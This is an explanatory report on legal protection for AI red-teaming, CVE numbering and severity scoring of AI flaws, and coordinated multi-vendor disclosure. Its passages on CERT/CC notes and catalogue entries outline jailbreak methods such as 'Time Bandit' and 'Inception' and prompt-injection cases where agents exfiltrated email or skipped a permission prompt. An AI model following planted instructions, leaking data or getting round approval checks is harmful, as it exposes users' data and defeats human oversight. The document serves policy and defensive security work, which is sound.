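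The Justice Department showed some support for the proposal, according to Law360's *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration was willing to back an exemption similar to the one for security research. The supporters' evidence included an open letter, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, that described fear of legal action. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academic researchers argued in a letter to the Office that evidence of this fear was sufficient, because the Office had not required proof of lawsuits or formal legal threats when it considered related exemptions (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024).

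In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption for AI research, and the Library of Congress followed its advice that October. The Office reasoned that researchers' problems came from the companies that control the platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). For example, an exemption would not restore the account of a researcher suspended for breaking a company's terms. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). Another official told IPWatchdog that the Office was not judging the merits of the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption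 in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The US Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption still helped researchers in one respect, because the Office reasoned that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 in the first place (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* stresses that this is not an exemption. Someone who broke encryption to study bias would probably still violate section 1201, while someone who did so for security research might be exempt. The next three-yearly review is due in 2027.

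### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 other researchers and lawyers proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue good-faith researchers or penalize their accounts. The open letter later cited in the copyright proceedings called for the same kind of protection. Its signatures show that the signers were concerned about the lack of protection, but not how many had abandoned a study because of it.

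To see what protection already existed, the group examined the policies of seven developers.

| Developer | Protection for testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Offers appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's discretion | Yes | No | No |
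| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research, at the company's discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Stress testing allowed if the tester reports harmful output | No | No | No |

OpenAI added model-safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the proposal, but the researchers still found the safe harbor's scope ambiguous. They emailed the company to ask how its usage policy applied to research and received no answer.

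#### A promise not to sue

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to bring DMCA claims against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that purpose only. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

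In return, the researcher would test only the systems listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would also avoid harming users and stop if she came across other people's data. These duties are standard in software security, but here the protected research would cover any model behaviour the usage policy forbids, from hate speech to dangerous instructions.

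Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

#### A promise not to suspend accounts

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so the proposal also includes a technical safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to run it without leaving every decision to the company.

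A company could let universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers in advance. Each organization would receive its own access keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse connected to those keys. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. However, the company might choose only a few friendly partners.

Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance, listing the investigators, their institution, the access key, the sensitive topics and the timetable. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether its owner belonged to a recognized institution and had followed the disclosure rules, and whether the prompts matched the plan. The company could suspend unregistered accounts as usual. Suspended researchers could appeal to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

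Both methods favour people with institutional backing. Southen was an independent artist, so he might not have qualified for registration even though his findings were useful. In software security, protection generally depends on what finders do, regardless of their employer, and the same is true of the proposal's legal promise.

### Objections and replies

Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise depends on a person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Criminals therefore could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, as companies may fear. Someone who obtained attack code and used it, or never reported the flaw, would not be protected. A company could also still act against malicious users.

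This reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can decide a year later that someone lied about her purpose, but if the company left her account open and she obtained instructions for making a pathogen, nobody can take them back. For such subjects, advance approval makes more sense than an appeal after a suspension, and Anthropic already vets the people it pays to test its biological safeguards. The same caution is hard to justify for someone measuring bias in a model's job advice. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off between wider access and misuse needs more empirical study.

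Good faith is also hard to judge from a chat log, because a tester looking for dangerous answers may type exactly what a criminal would. Registration and quick reporting provide better evidence of good faith than the prompts do. Independent reviewers would still need access to confidential logs, and somebody would have to pay them.

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. It can still protect testers against a hacking charge, because CFAA liability depends largely on authorization, which the system's owner can give. Albert and colleagues say that access liability would no longer be a concern for a tester who had obtained permission in advance. But a company can authorize tests only of its own systems. If an assistant can read a calendar run by a different firm, the assistant's developer cannot authorize a test that breaks into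 the calendar. Both groups therefore want governments to act as well, and Albert and colleagues recommend amending the CFAA.

### Company and platform promises since 2024

Piao and colleagues observed that vendors promising researchers legal protection typically put the safe harbor in a section of the disclosure policy separate from the general legal terms. These clauses normally cover only work within the program's scope, so a researcher who works on an excluded flaw can lose both legal protection and payment. Most vendors that address jailbreaks exclude them, so researchers who study jailbreaks are the least protected.

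The companies' general terms still restrict testing. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 forbade users to bypass its safety mitigations, and Anthropic's usage policy forbade deliberate jailbreaking without prior authorization. In 2026 both companies run programs that authorize testing on particular subjects, but someone testing a different subject still needs to ask for permission or accept the risk of testing without it.

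HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programs for other organizations, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized, take no legal action over it, and waive conflicting terms to a limited extent. They also agree to support researchers who face claims from others. The safe harbor closely resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal and saves each company from drafting its own text. But it covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and it doesn't protect researchers who test the systems of companies that haven't adopted it.

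### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member countries to criminalize intentional access to a computer system without right, at least where the person gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the only basis for criminal liability. A jailbreak might still raise the question of whether a model's refusal training or filter counts as a security measure. In 2023, Belgium introduced legal protection for people who find and report vulnerabilities, and in 2025, Portugal exempted some good-faith security research from punishment. Both laws were written for security weaknesses, so they may not protect someone testing for bias.

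The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give selected independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, covers only the most advanced models and protects only evaluators the company has accepted, so an ordinary user who finds a flaw gains little from it.

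The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no public-interest defence. In a 1999 case about an employee who looked at customer accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data did not extend to other data of the same kind. A prosecutor could reason similarly about a tester who extracted restricted information through an ordinary chatbot account, but would have a much weaker case against one whose jailbreak only produced rude text. In December 2025 the security minister said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

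### Child sexual abuse material

Unlike other safety research, testing whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may create an illegal image. US federal law punishes knowing possession and has no general exception for research. It also covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, though courts are still deciding how far the law can punish possession of wholly synthetic images. An AI company that waives its right to sue still cannot give anyone permission to possess this material.

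Reporting such a flaw is also dangerous, because the finder would normally attach the output as proof, and sending the file could be another offence. A company or database that received it would have to deal with illegal material. Of the 12 reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues later compared for FLARE-AI, only one gave any guidance on this. A tester can reduce the risk by checking separately whether a model generates adult sexual images and ordinary images of children, without asking it to combine them. The results may suggest that the model could produce illegal images, but they do not show whether its safeguards would stop it.

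Only legislation can remove this obstacle. In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorized bodies, including AI developers and child-protection organizations, test models for this ability. Longpre and colleagues had similarly asked governments in 2024 for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing of illegal content. Under the amendment, a researcher without authorization would still commit an offence by generating the images, so she would have to report her suspicions to an authorized organization.

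## Catalogue numbers and severity scores for AI flaws

After a vendor confirms a flaw, users of the affected product need to know about it. In software security, they usually learn of it from a CVE record.

A catalogue entry can work well for a flaw in an AI product. In October 2026 GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and building software, published CVE-2026-96893. A logged-in user could plant text in the instructions of GitLab's AI agent and perhaps make it run commands in someone else's name. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the copy of the record in GCVE's database, lists the affected versions and the releases that fix each of them. An administrator running version 19.3.2 can see that she is exposed and upgrade to 19.3.5 without understanding prompt injection.

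An entry for a flaw in a model would instead have to name the model and version, describe the kind of request that causes the failure and give the failure rate. The remedy would be hardest to fill in. If OLMo's tendency to invent laws had received an entry, the remedy would have been the warning in its model card. Even the version listed for a chatbot on a vendor's servers could be out of date within days, because vendors change models without notice.

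### Two early machine-learning cases

Proofpoint sells a filter that blocks malicious email. In 2019, the headers of filtered messages contained the scores its machine-learning model had assigned. Researchers could collect these scores, train a copy of the model on them and use the copy to find emails that the real filter would rate as harmless. Giving out less information fixed the flaw, which became CVE-2019-20634. Cattell and colleagues identify this as the first CVE number for a problem caused by a machine-learning model.

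Even this entry fits the catalogue awkwardly. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a category that has little to do with copying a model. Its severity rating is 3.7, which is low. According to the security company Intruder's breakdown, this reflects only a minor loss of confidentiality from the leaked scores. The rating does not account for malicious emails that might later get through.

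In the same year, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that appending certain strings of text to a malicious file could hide it from Cylance's antivirus product, which uses a neural network to judge files. Skylight reported success with about 85% of the files it tried, and Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Cylance learned of the flaw on the day Skylight published it and sent customers a patch three days later.

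CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists no CVE number for this flaw and leaves the severity fields blank. CERT/CC gives no reason, but its analysis suggests the reason was that it expected no easy solution. Proofpoint could remove the scores from its headers, whereas Cylance had removed only the features most open to tampering, and CERT/CC thought the remaining ones were almost certainly enough for attackers to exploit. It advised customers to use other kinds of detection as well. Cylance maintained that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability, so a catalogue entry listing the patch as the fix would have favoured its account over CERT/CC's.

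### Prompt injection in Copilot and coding assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In 2025 Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee an email. Copilot read the email, followed the instructions in it, collected other material and encoded it in a web request that the attacker could see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces the flaw to Copilot's combination of reading outside messages, having access to internal data, following instructions in what it read and being able to send requests out. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and knew of no attacks on customers.

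Microsoft gave the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711. The copy of the record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) is labelled "Exclusively Hosted Service" and has a dash in place of a version number. Customers had nothing to install, but they could learn from the entry that outsiders could have read their data.

They might not have found out any other way. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail inbox and send the contents to an attacker. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Under the policy OpenAI (2025) published that November, the company generally gives CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. So when two companies have nearly the same flaw, the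 catalogue may list only one.

Coding assistants fit the catalogue better because developers install them on their own computers. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists several entries for Anthropic's Claude Code, including a command injection flaw fixed in version 1.0.20 and a data leak that users can fix by updating to 2.0.65.

A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a kit for building AI agents, shows why a vendor can fix such problems. One of the tools asks a person for permission before an agent runs Python code. With a crafted prompt, an attacker could get the agent to call that tool through a second one, with a setting that turned off the permission request. Version 0.8.5 blocks this route. An agent that follows malicious instructions should now have to ask permission again, although the update does not make the underlying model better at recognising them.

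### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC publishes its own vulnerability notes, which do not depend on a CVE number. One of them, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit". The user sets a conversation in a historical period, asks about methods of the time and gradually moves on to forbidden subjects. CERT/CC's analysts reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT deleted their prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC notified OpenAI 45 days before publishing the note, as it would for ordinary software, and OpenAI had mitigated the problem by the time the note came out.

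In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. In one, called "Inception", the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it where the safeguards do not apply. CERT/CC listed eight affected chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In the other, the user asks the chatbot how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden questions and ordinary ones.

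The vendor statuses in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) show how badly the format fits AI flaws. DeepSeek is listed as "Not Affected" by Inception, although its chatbot is on the list of affected products. For ordinary software, this status would mean that the product did not contain the faulty code. In its published reply, DeepSeek objects to the classification because it regards the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The other six vendors are listed as "Unknown" with no statement, although CERT/CC's summary reports that various vendors had replied and changed their services.

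Neither CERT/CC note lists a CVE number. A chatbot operator could use the descriptions to test their system, but a customer could not tell from them whether a particular service was still vulnerable.

### Which AI problems qualify for a CVE number

The CVE Program has been working on guidance for AI since August 2024, when it set up an AI working group, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, show that the group was drafting a document in January 2025. By October it had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI features, concentrating on prompt injection and on model files that run hidden code when loaded. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted more precise wording on how a vulnerability differs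 from a weakness or an exploit, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this position in more detail. It proposes that a model flaw should get a CVE number only if the model failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security property, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA concludes that almost no model flaw meets either condition. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the database runs the query as designed and the fault lies with the application that let an attacker write the query. On this view, jailbreaks, copying a model through its answers and extracting its training data are risks that come with any model, and an entry for each would only repeat that fact.

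NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models whose training data someone has poisoned so that they misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. The resulting file is a distinct object, so a catalogue could be used to identify it and warn people about it. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers other measures, such as checking where model files come from.

The argument is strong for jailbreaks, because an entry is of little use if it gives users nothing to install or switch off. It is weaker for open-weight models. If such a model has memorised someone's private details, anyone with the file can try to extract them, and there may be no application to filter the model's answers. The Cylance flaw is also hard to blame on surrounding software, since customers were paying for the neural network's classifications.

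Zafran, a security company, argues the opposite, that the lack of identifiers for AI problems delays repairs. Both companies have a commercial interest, as NVIDIA profits from the spread of AI models and Zafran from vulnerability management. In practice, OpenAI's assignment policy is consistent with NVIDIA's view, since it excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and directs people to other reporting channels. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report that participants at a forum that July found gaps in how the program assigns numbers and identifies products, but reached no clear consensus on broader changes.

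### New weakness categories

The Common Weakness Enumeration, which supplies the "type" in a CVE record, has changed faster. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains it, added a category for software that fails to check the output of generative AI (CWE-1426) in version 4.15 and revised an older one on inputs altered to fool a model (CWE-1039), as described in PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*. Version 4.16 added CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts in which a model cannot tell users' text from the developer's instructions.

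By mid-October 2026, 19 CVE records used CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. The catalogue contains more prompt injections than that, because many records use older categories. Microsoft's Copilot entry is under general injection, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), on Copilot in Word, is under command injection.

According to the guidance for CWE-1427 in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, a different category may be right if the root cause is a jailbreak or a third-party source that the software should not have trusted. Yet one of the 19 records concerns MoviePilot, a media manager whose AI agent could run an attacker's commands after reading a web page. The categories are therefore not a reliable guide to how common prompt injection is, and anyone who wants to know would have to read the records' descriptions.

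### Scoring an email leak and a jailbreak

CVSS version 3.1 calculates a base score from eight metrics. Four describe how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether another user must take part. Three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw.

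Each answer has a fixed weight. If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × network × complexity × account × user action
- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)), where C, I and A are the weights for the three kinds of loss
- Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place (10 at most), or 0 if the impact is 0

The NVD rated the Copilot email leak as a network attack (0.85) of low complexity (0.77) that requires no account (0.85) and no user action (0.85), according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It rated the confidentiality loss as high (0.56) and the other losses as zero. These ratings give an exploitability score of 3.887 and an impact score of 3.595, which add up to 7.482 and round up to 7.5.

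Microsoft scored the same flaw at 9.3. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), its answers differ in only two places. Microsoft counted a small loss of integrity and recorded a changed scope, which brings in a formula that produces higher scores. Either view of the scope is defensible, since Copilot, which had the flaw, can be treated as separate from the emails and documents that held the stolen data, or all of Microsoft 365 can be treated as one system.

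Other answers are just as open to dispute. A planted email may do nothing until the victim asks the assistant a question that leads it to read the message. Microsoft and the NVD did not count this as user action, but GitLab did for its 2026 prompt injection. CVSS also has no field for a success rate, so a scorer can only rate the complexity of an attack that works one time in ten as "low" or "high". The table shows how far these decisions could move the scores of an email leak and a jailbreak that anyone can use without an account.

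| Flaw | Scorer's decision | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Email leak | Microsoft's answers | 9.3 (critical) |
| Email leak | NVD's answers | 7.5 (high) |
| Email leak | NVD's answers, but the victim's question is a user action | 6.5 (medium) |
| Email leak | As above, and a low success rate means high complexity | 5.3 (medium) |
| Jailbreak | No loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | 0 (none) |
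| Jailbreak | Getting past the safeguards is a low loss of integrity | 5.3 (medium) |
| Jailbreak | Getting past the safeguards is a high loss of integrity | 7.5 (high) |

People scoring an email leak at least agree that somebody lost confidential data, but a jailbreak's CVSS score depends almost entirely on whether the scorer counts a safeguard's failure as a loss of integrity. CVSS was not written with that question in mind. If the failure does not count, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

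CVSS rates damage to computer systems and the data in them, so an answer containing a rude poem would receive the same score as one containing instructions for making a nerve agent. A login requirement, however, would lower a score of 5.3 to 4.3. One form of Time Bandit worked without a login, while the other, through ChatGPT's search function, required one. CVSS version 4 has an optional rating for human safety, but it does not change the base score.

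A severity score can also conflict with the flaw's description. CVE-2024-3303, a GitLab vulnerability, let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). The record in CIRCL's database lists the loss of integrity as high, although the description mentions only reading. The overall score is 6.4, nearly three points below Microsoft's score for a similar leak, partly because GitLab judged that the attack was complex and required an account.

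### Other ways to rate severity

Some CVE records now include a second assessment that does not use a single number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) answers three questions from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate it, and whether it gives them partial or total control. For the Copilot leak, its answers were "none", "yes" and "total". A company can use these answers to decide how quickly to act without settling the question of scope. The method still measures control over a system, so it does not help with jailbreaks.

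Schemes designed for AI change what scorers measure. Microsoft's AI severity table rates a prompt injection mainly by what the attacker achieves and whether the victim has to act, which suits flaws that leak email. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has a project that adjusts a CVSS score for traits of AI agents, such as how independently they act and which tools they can use. Because the project starts from the CVSS score, it also starts with any error in that score.

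0DIN, a Mozilla program that buys reports of flaws in AI models, rates jailbreaks by how many vendors and models they affect, how many forbidden subjects they work on and how good the answers are. This separates a universal jailbreak from a narrow one, which CVSS cannot do. But the rating depends on which forbidden subjects the testers choose, and a narrow jailbreak on a very dangerous subject could score low. Anthropic and other companies will also have to weigh breadth against danger in the common jailbreak rating they are developing.

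### Registries for AI flaws and incidents

Several registries accept AI problems that the CVE Program leaves out. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, assigns its own numbers to flaws. The Cylance bypass, which has no CVE number, is AVID-2023-V004. The entry in AVID (2023) lists the affected products, the kind of attack (an adversarial example) and the stage at which it occurs (deployment), and links to Skylight's account. This is useful to people who study such attacks, but an administrator would have to look elsewhere for the version and the patch.

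The AI Incident Database records events rather than defects. Journalists, users and researchers submit reports, and editors review each one by hand. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it, dated up to December 2024. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies, one of them on the Proofpoint filter. Defenders can use it to plan tests, but it does not list products that need repair.

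Longpre and colleagues compared the reporting forms of these registries and 0DIN.

| Registry | What it accepts | Fields on the form | Required fields |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 19 | 7 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 53 | 15 |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | 10 | 9 |

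Of the four registries, only the AI Incident Database allowed anonymous reports. AVID sorts problems by domain, 0DIN by the attacker's tactics and ATLAS by impact and harm, so entries are hard to convert from one registry to another, and a finder who wants to list a flaw in several has to describe it again for each.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a single list of model flaws, Common Flaws and Exposures, as a counterpart to the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They point out that a number alone is not enough, because a full NVD entry also gives the product's standard name, the type of weakness and the severity, and AI has no agreed standard for any of these. They are fairly optimistic, because software security once lacked such standards too, and agreed on its weakness types only after separate projects had merged their lists. A list of flaws would also have to record what each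 model is for, since their definition of a flaw depends on it, so they suggest a further catalogue of common uses.

### Capacity

Any plan to add AI flaws to the CVE catalogue must account for the growth in ordinary software entries. In April 2025 the US government's contract with MITRE to run the CVE Program nearly expired, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) says the program is still recovering from that year's crisis. More than 530 organisations can now assign CVE numbers. One of them, GitHub, had already published over 7,000 in 2026, which a staff member believed was an annual record for any numbering authority.

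In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams forecast about 50,000 new entries for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that the average had reached 174 a day by spring, up from 132 in 2025. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, who calculated that average, expected about 70,000 for the year. The total was already near 70,000 by mid-September, so the average since the spring must have exceeded 300 a day.

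Much of the pressure comes from AI tools that find defects in software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that want to number such defects in other people's products. For six months, a person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence and propose a fix where feasible. Companies may not assign numbers to flaws with no real relevance to security, even if an attack is technically possible.

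A catalogue that accepted every working jailbreak prompt would be overwhelmed. Gray Swan's contest with the UK AI Security Institute produced almost as many successful attacks on AI agents as there were CVE entries in the first eight and a half months of 2026. Like bounty staff, the CVE Program would have trouble telling which attacks were duplicates.

The strain also makes scores harder to check. If NIST had already stopped routinely adding second scores in 2025, the Copilot entry would probably have shown only Microsoft's 9.3, without NIST's 7.5.

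## Getting one report to every developer it affects

Someone who finds a defect in a web browser usually has one company to notify. Someone whose jailbreak works on many chatbots might need to notify a dozen organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in all the forms could take a day or more. Few people will do that for no reward, so a flaw that affects many companies is often reported to only one.

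### Why one flaw affects many companies

Attacks carry over from one model to another partly because developers train on much of the same internet text and teach refusals through similar examples, so their safeguards tend to have similar gaps. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues tuned strings of apparently meaningless text until the strings got past the safeguards of open-weight models. The same strings worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the researchers could not see.

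Plain-language tricks can also work across different companies' products. In mid-2026 the security company LayerX told AI-equipped web browsers that they were playing a game, which could lead a browser to try to hack a website. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that the trick worked on several companies' products, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem.

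An attack that works on one model may not work on others. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Someone has to test other models to learn whether they share a weakness, and a finder who does so may break each company's terms of service.

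Companies also end up with the same flaws because they build products on each other's models. If a model follows instructions hidden in emails, every mail assistant that runs on it may do the same. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that a finder might notice a problem in one system but will not check whether every other vendor has the same weakness.

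Software that connects models to other systems can also spread flaws. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard that lets AI assistants work with other programs. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP and bypassed security checks in an Amazon Web Services product. By 25 November 2026, fixes were available for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of those they had reported privately still had no fix. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, and Anthropic cannot patch other companies' software.

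#### Who should fix a shared flaw

For the mail assistant that forwards invoices, the model's developer could train the model to resist planted instructions, which would help every product that uses the model but would not guarantee that any of them was safe. The assistant's maker could require the user to approve each outgoing message, which would prevent the theft in that product but not in others. Both companies need the report, and each can plausibly argue that the other should act.

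Open-weight models add another difficulty. If a company has downloaded a model and trained it further, its copy keeps the flaw even after the original developer releases a corrected version. The developer may not know that the company exists, and so may be unable to warn it.

### How security handles shared defects

Software vendors also share code, and a defect in one widely used component can affect hundreds of products. The finder can send a single report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose analysts identify and contact vendors that might use the component. The vendors prepare patches under a common embargo, and CERT/CC publishes a note listing each vendor's status. CERT/CC manages these cases through an online platform called VINCE.

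A common date matters because the first patch shows attackers where to look in other vendors' products. But vendors work at different speeds, and some never answer. In 2022 Allen Householder of CERT/CC published Vultron, a formal protocol for cases with many parties. It tracks each vendor's progress separately, since one may have released a fix before another has read the report.

Coordination can fail even if all the vendors keep the secret. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in the Linux kernel and agreed on a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. A jailbreak that works on a dozen chatbots could also become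 public before vendors are ready, because thousands of people are trying variations of the same tricks.

#### CERT/CC's experience with AI

CERT/CC's early AI cases differed greatly in how many companies they affected. The 2019 flaw in Cylance's antivirus software involved one vendor. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites another CERT/CC note, on how attackers can cause arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A complete list of affected vendors would include nearly every company that uses such a classifier, so a coordinator could only issue a general warning.

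The "Inception" jailbreak was closer to an ordinary multi-vendor case because CERT/CC could name the affected chatbots. Most of the vendors gave no statement for CERT/CC's note, however, and a coordinator that can send every vendor the same report cannot make them say whether their products are still vulnerable.

Longpre and colleagues write that CERT/CC and similar coordinators have begun to include AI flaws in their normal work, but that people in the AI field have yet to make full use of them. They cite a 2024 report by Householder and other CERT/CC staff on the lessons of coordinating AI cases. Many AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that these coordinators existed.

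The Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, also has an AI Security Incident Response Team, led by McIlvenny. The team reviews AI reports with CERT/CC's analysts and, where warranted, arranges disclosure with the developers, vendors and companies that build on their models. McIlvenny says they can issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes. A jailbreak is more likely to get a note than a CVE number, since CERT/CC's two notes on jailbreaks in 2025 had no CVE numbers.

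### The 2025 proposal for a coordination centre

Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs and better ways to share findings. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues developed these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarizes a proposal under which finders would submit a standard report and follow rules of engagement that limit how they test. In return, developers would run disclosure programs that accept the full range of AI flaws, including those that carry over to other companies' models. According to the summary, the full paper also includes legal wording for protecting researchers and designs for bounties that cover flaws in general.

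Under the proposal, a Disclosure Coordination Center would decide who should receive each report, using tags on the report such as the system affected and the kind of harm. A report about a model that leaks personal data might go to its developer, to companies whose products use it and to a government agency. CERT/CC's analysts already make such decisions case by case, but tags would let software do the first round of sorting.

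A centre of this kind would need staff, money and the trust of competing companies. The following year, some of the same people released FLARE-AI, which provides a report form and routing software but leaves judging the reports to existing organisations.

### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. The table shows FLARE-AI beside eight of them. The previous section compared the other four, which are registries.

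| Reporting form | Systems covered | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Its own | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google AI bounty | Its own | No | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI content form | Its own | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Its own | No | Yes | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | No | Yes | 28–45 |
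| AIAAIC, a public incident collection | Any | No | No | 10 |
| OECD's proposed framework | Any | No | Yes | 29 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Yes | Yes | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 forms allow anonymous reports. Eight come from organisations with some process for sharing reports, for example with affected vendors or governments. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with each other, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw.

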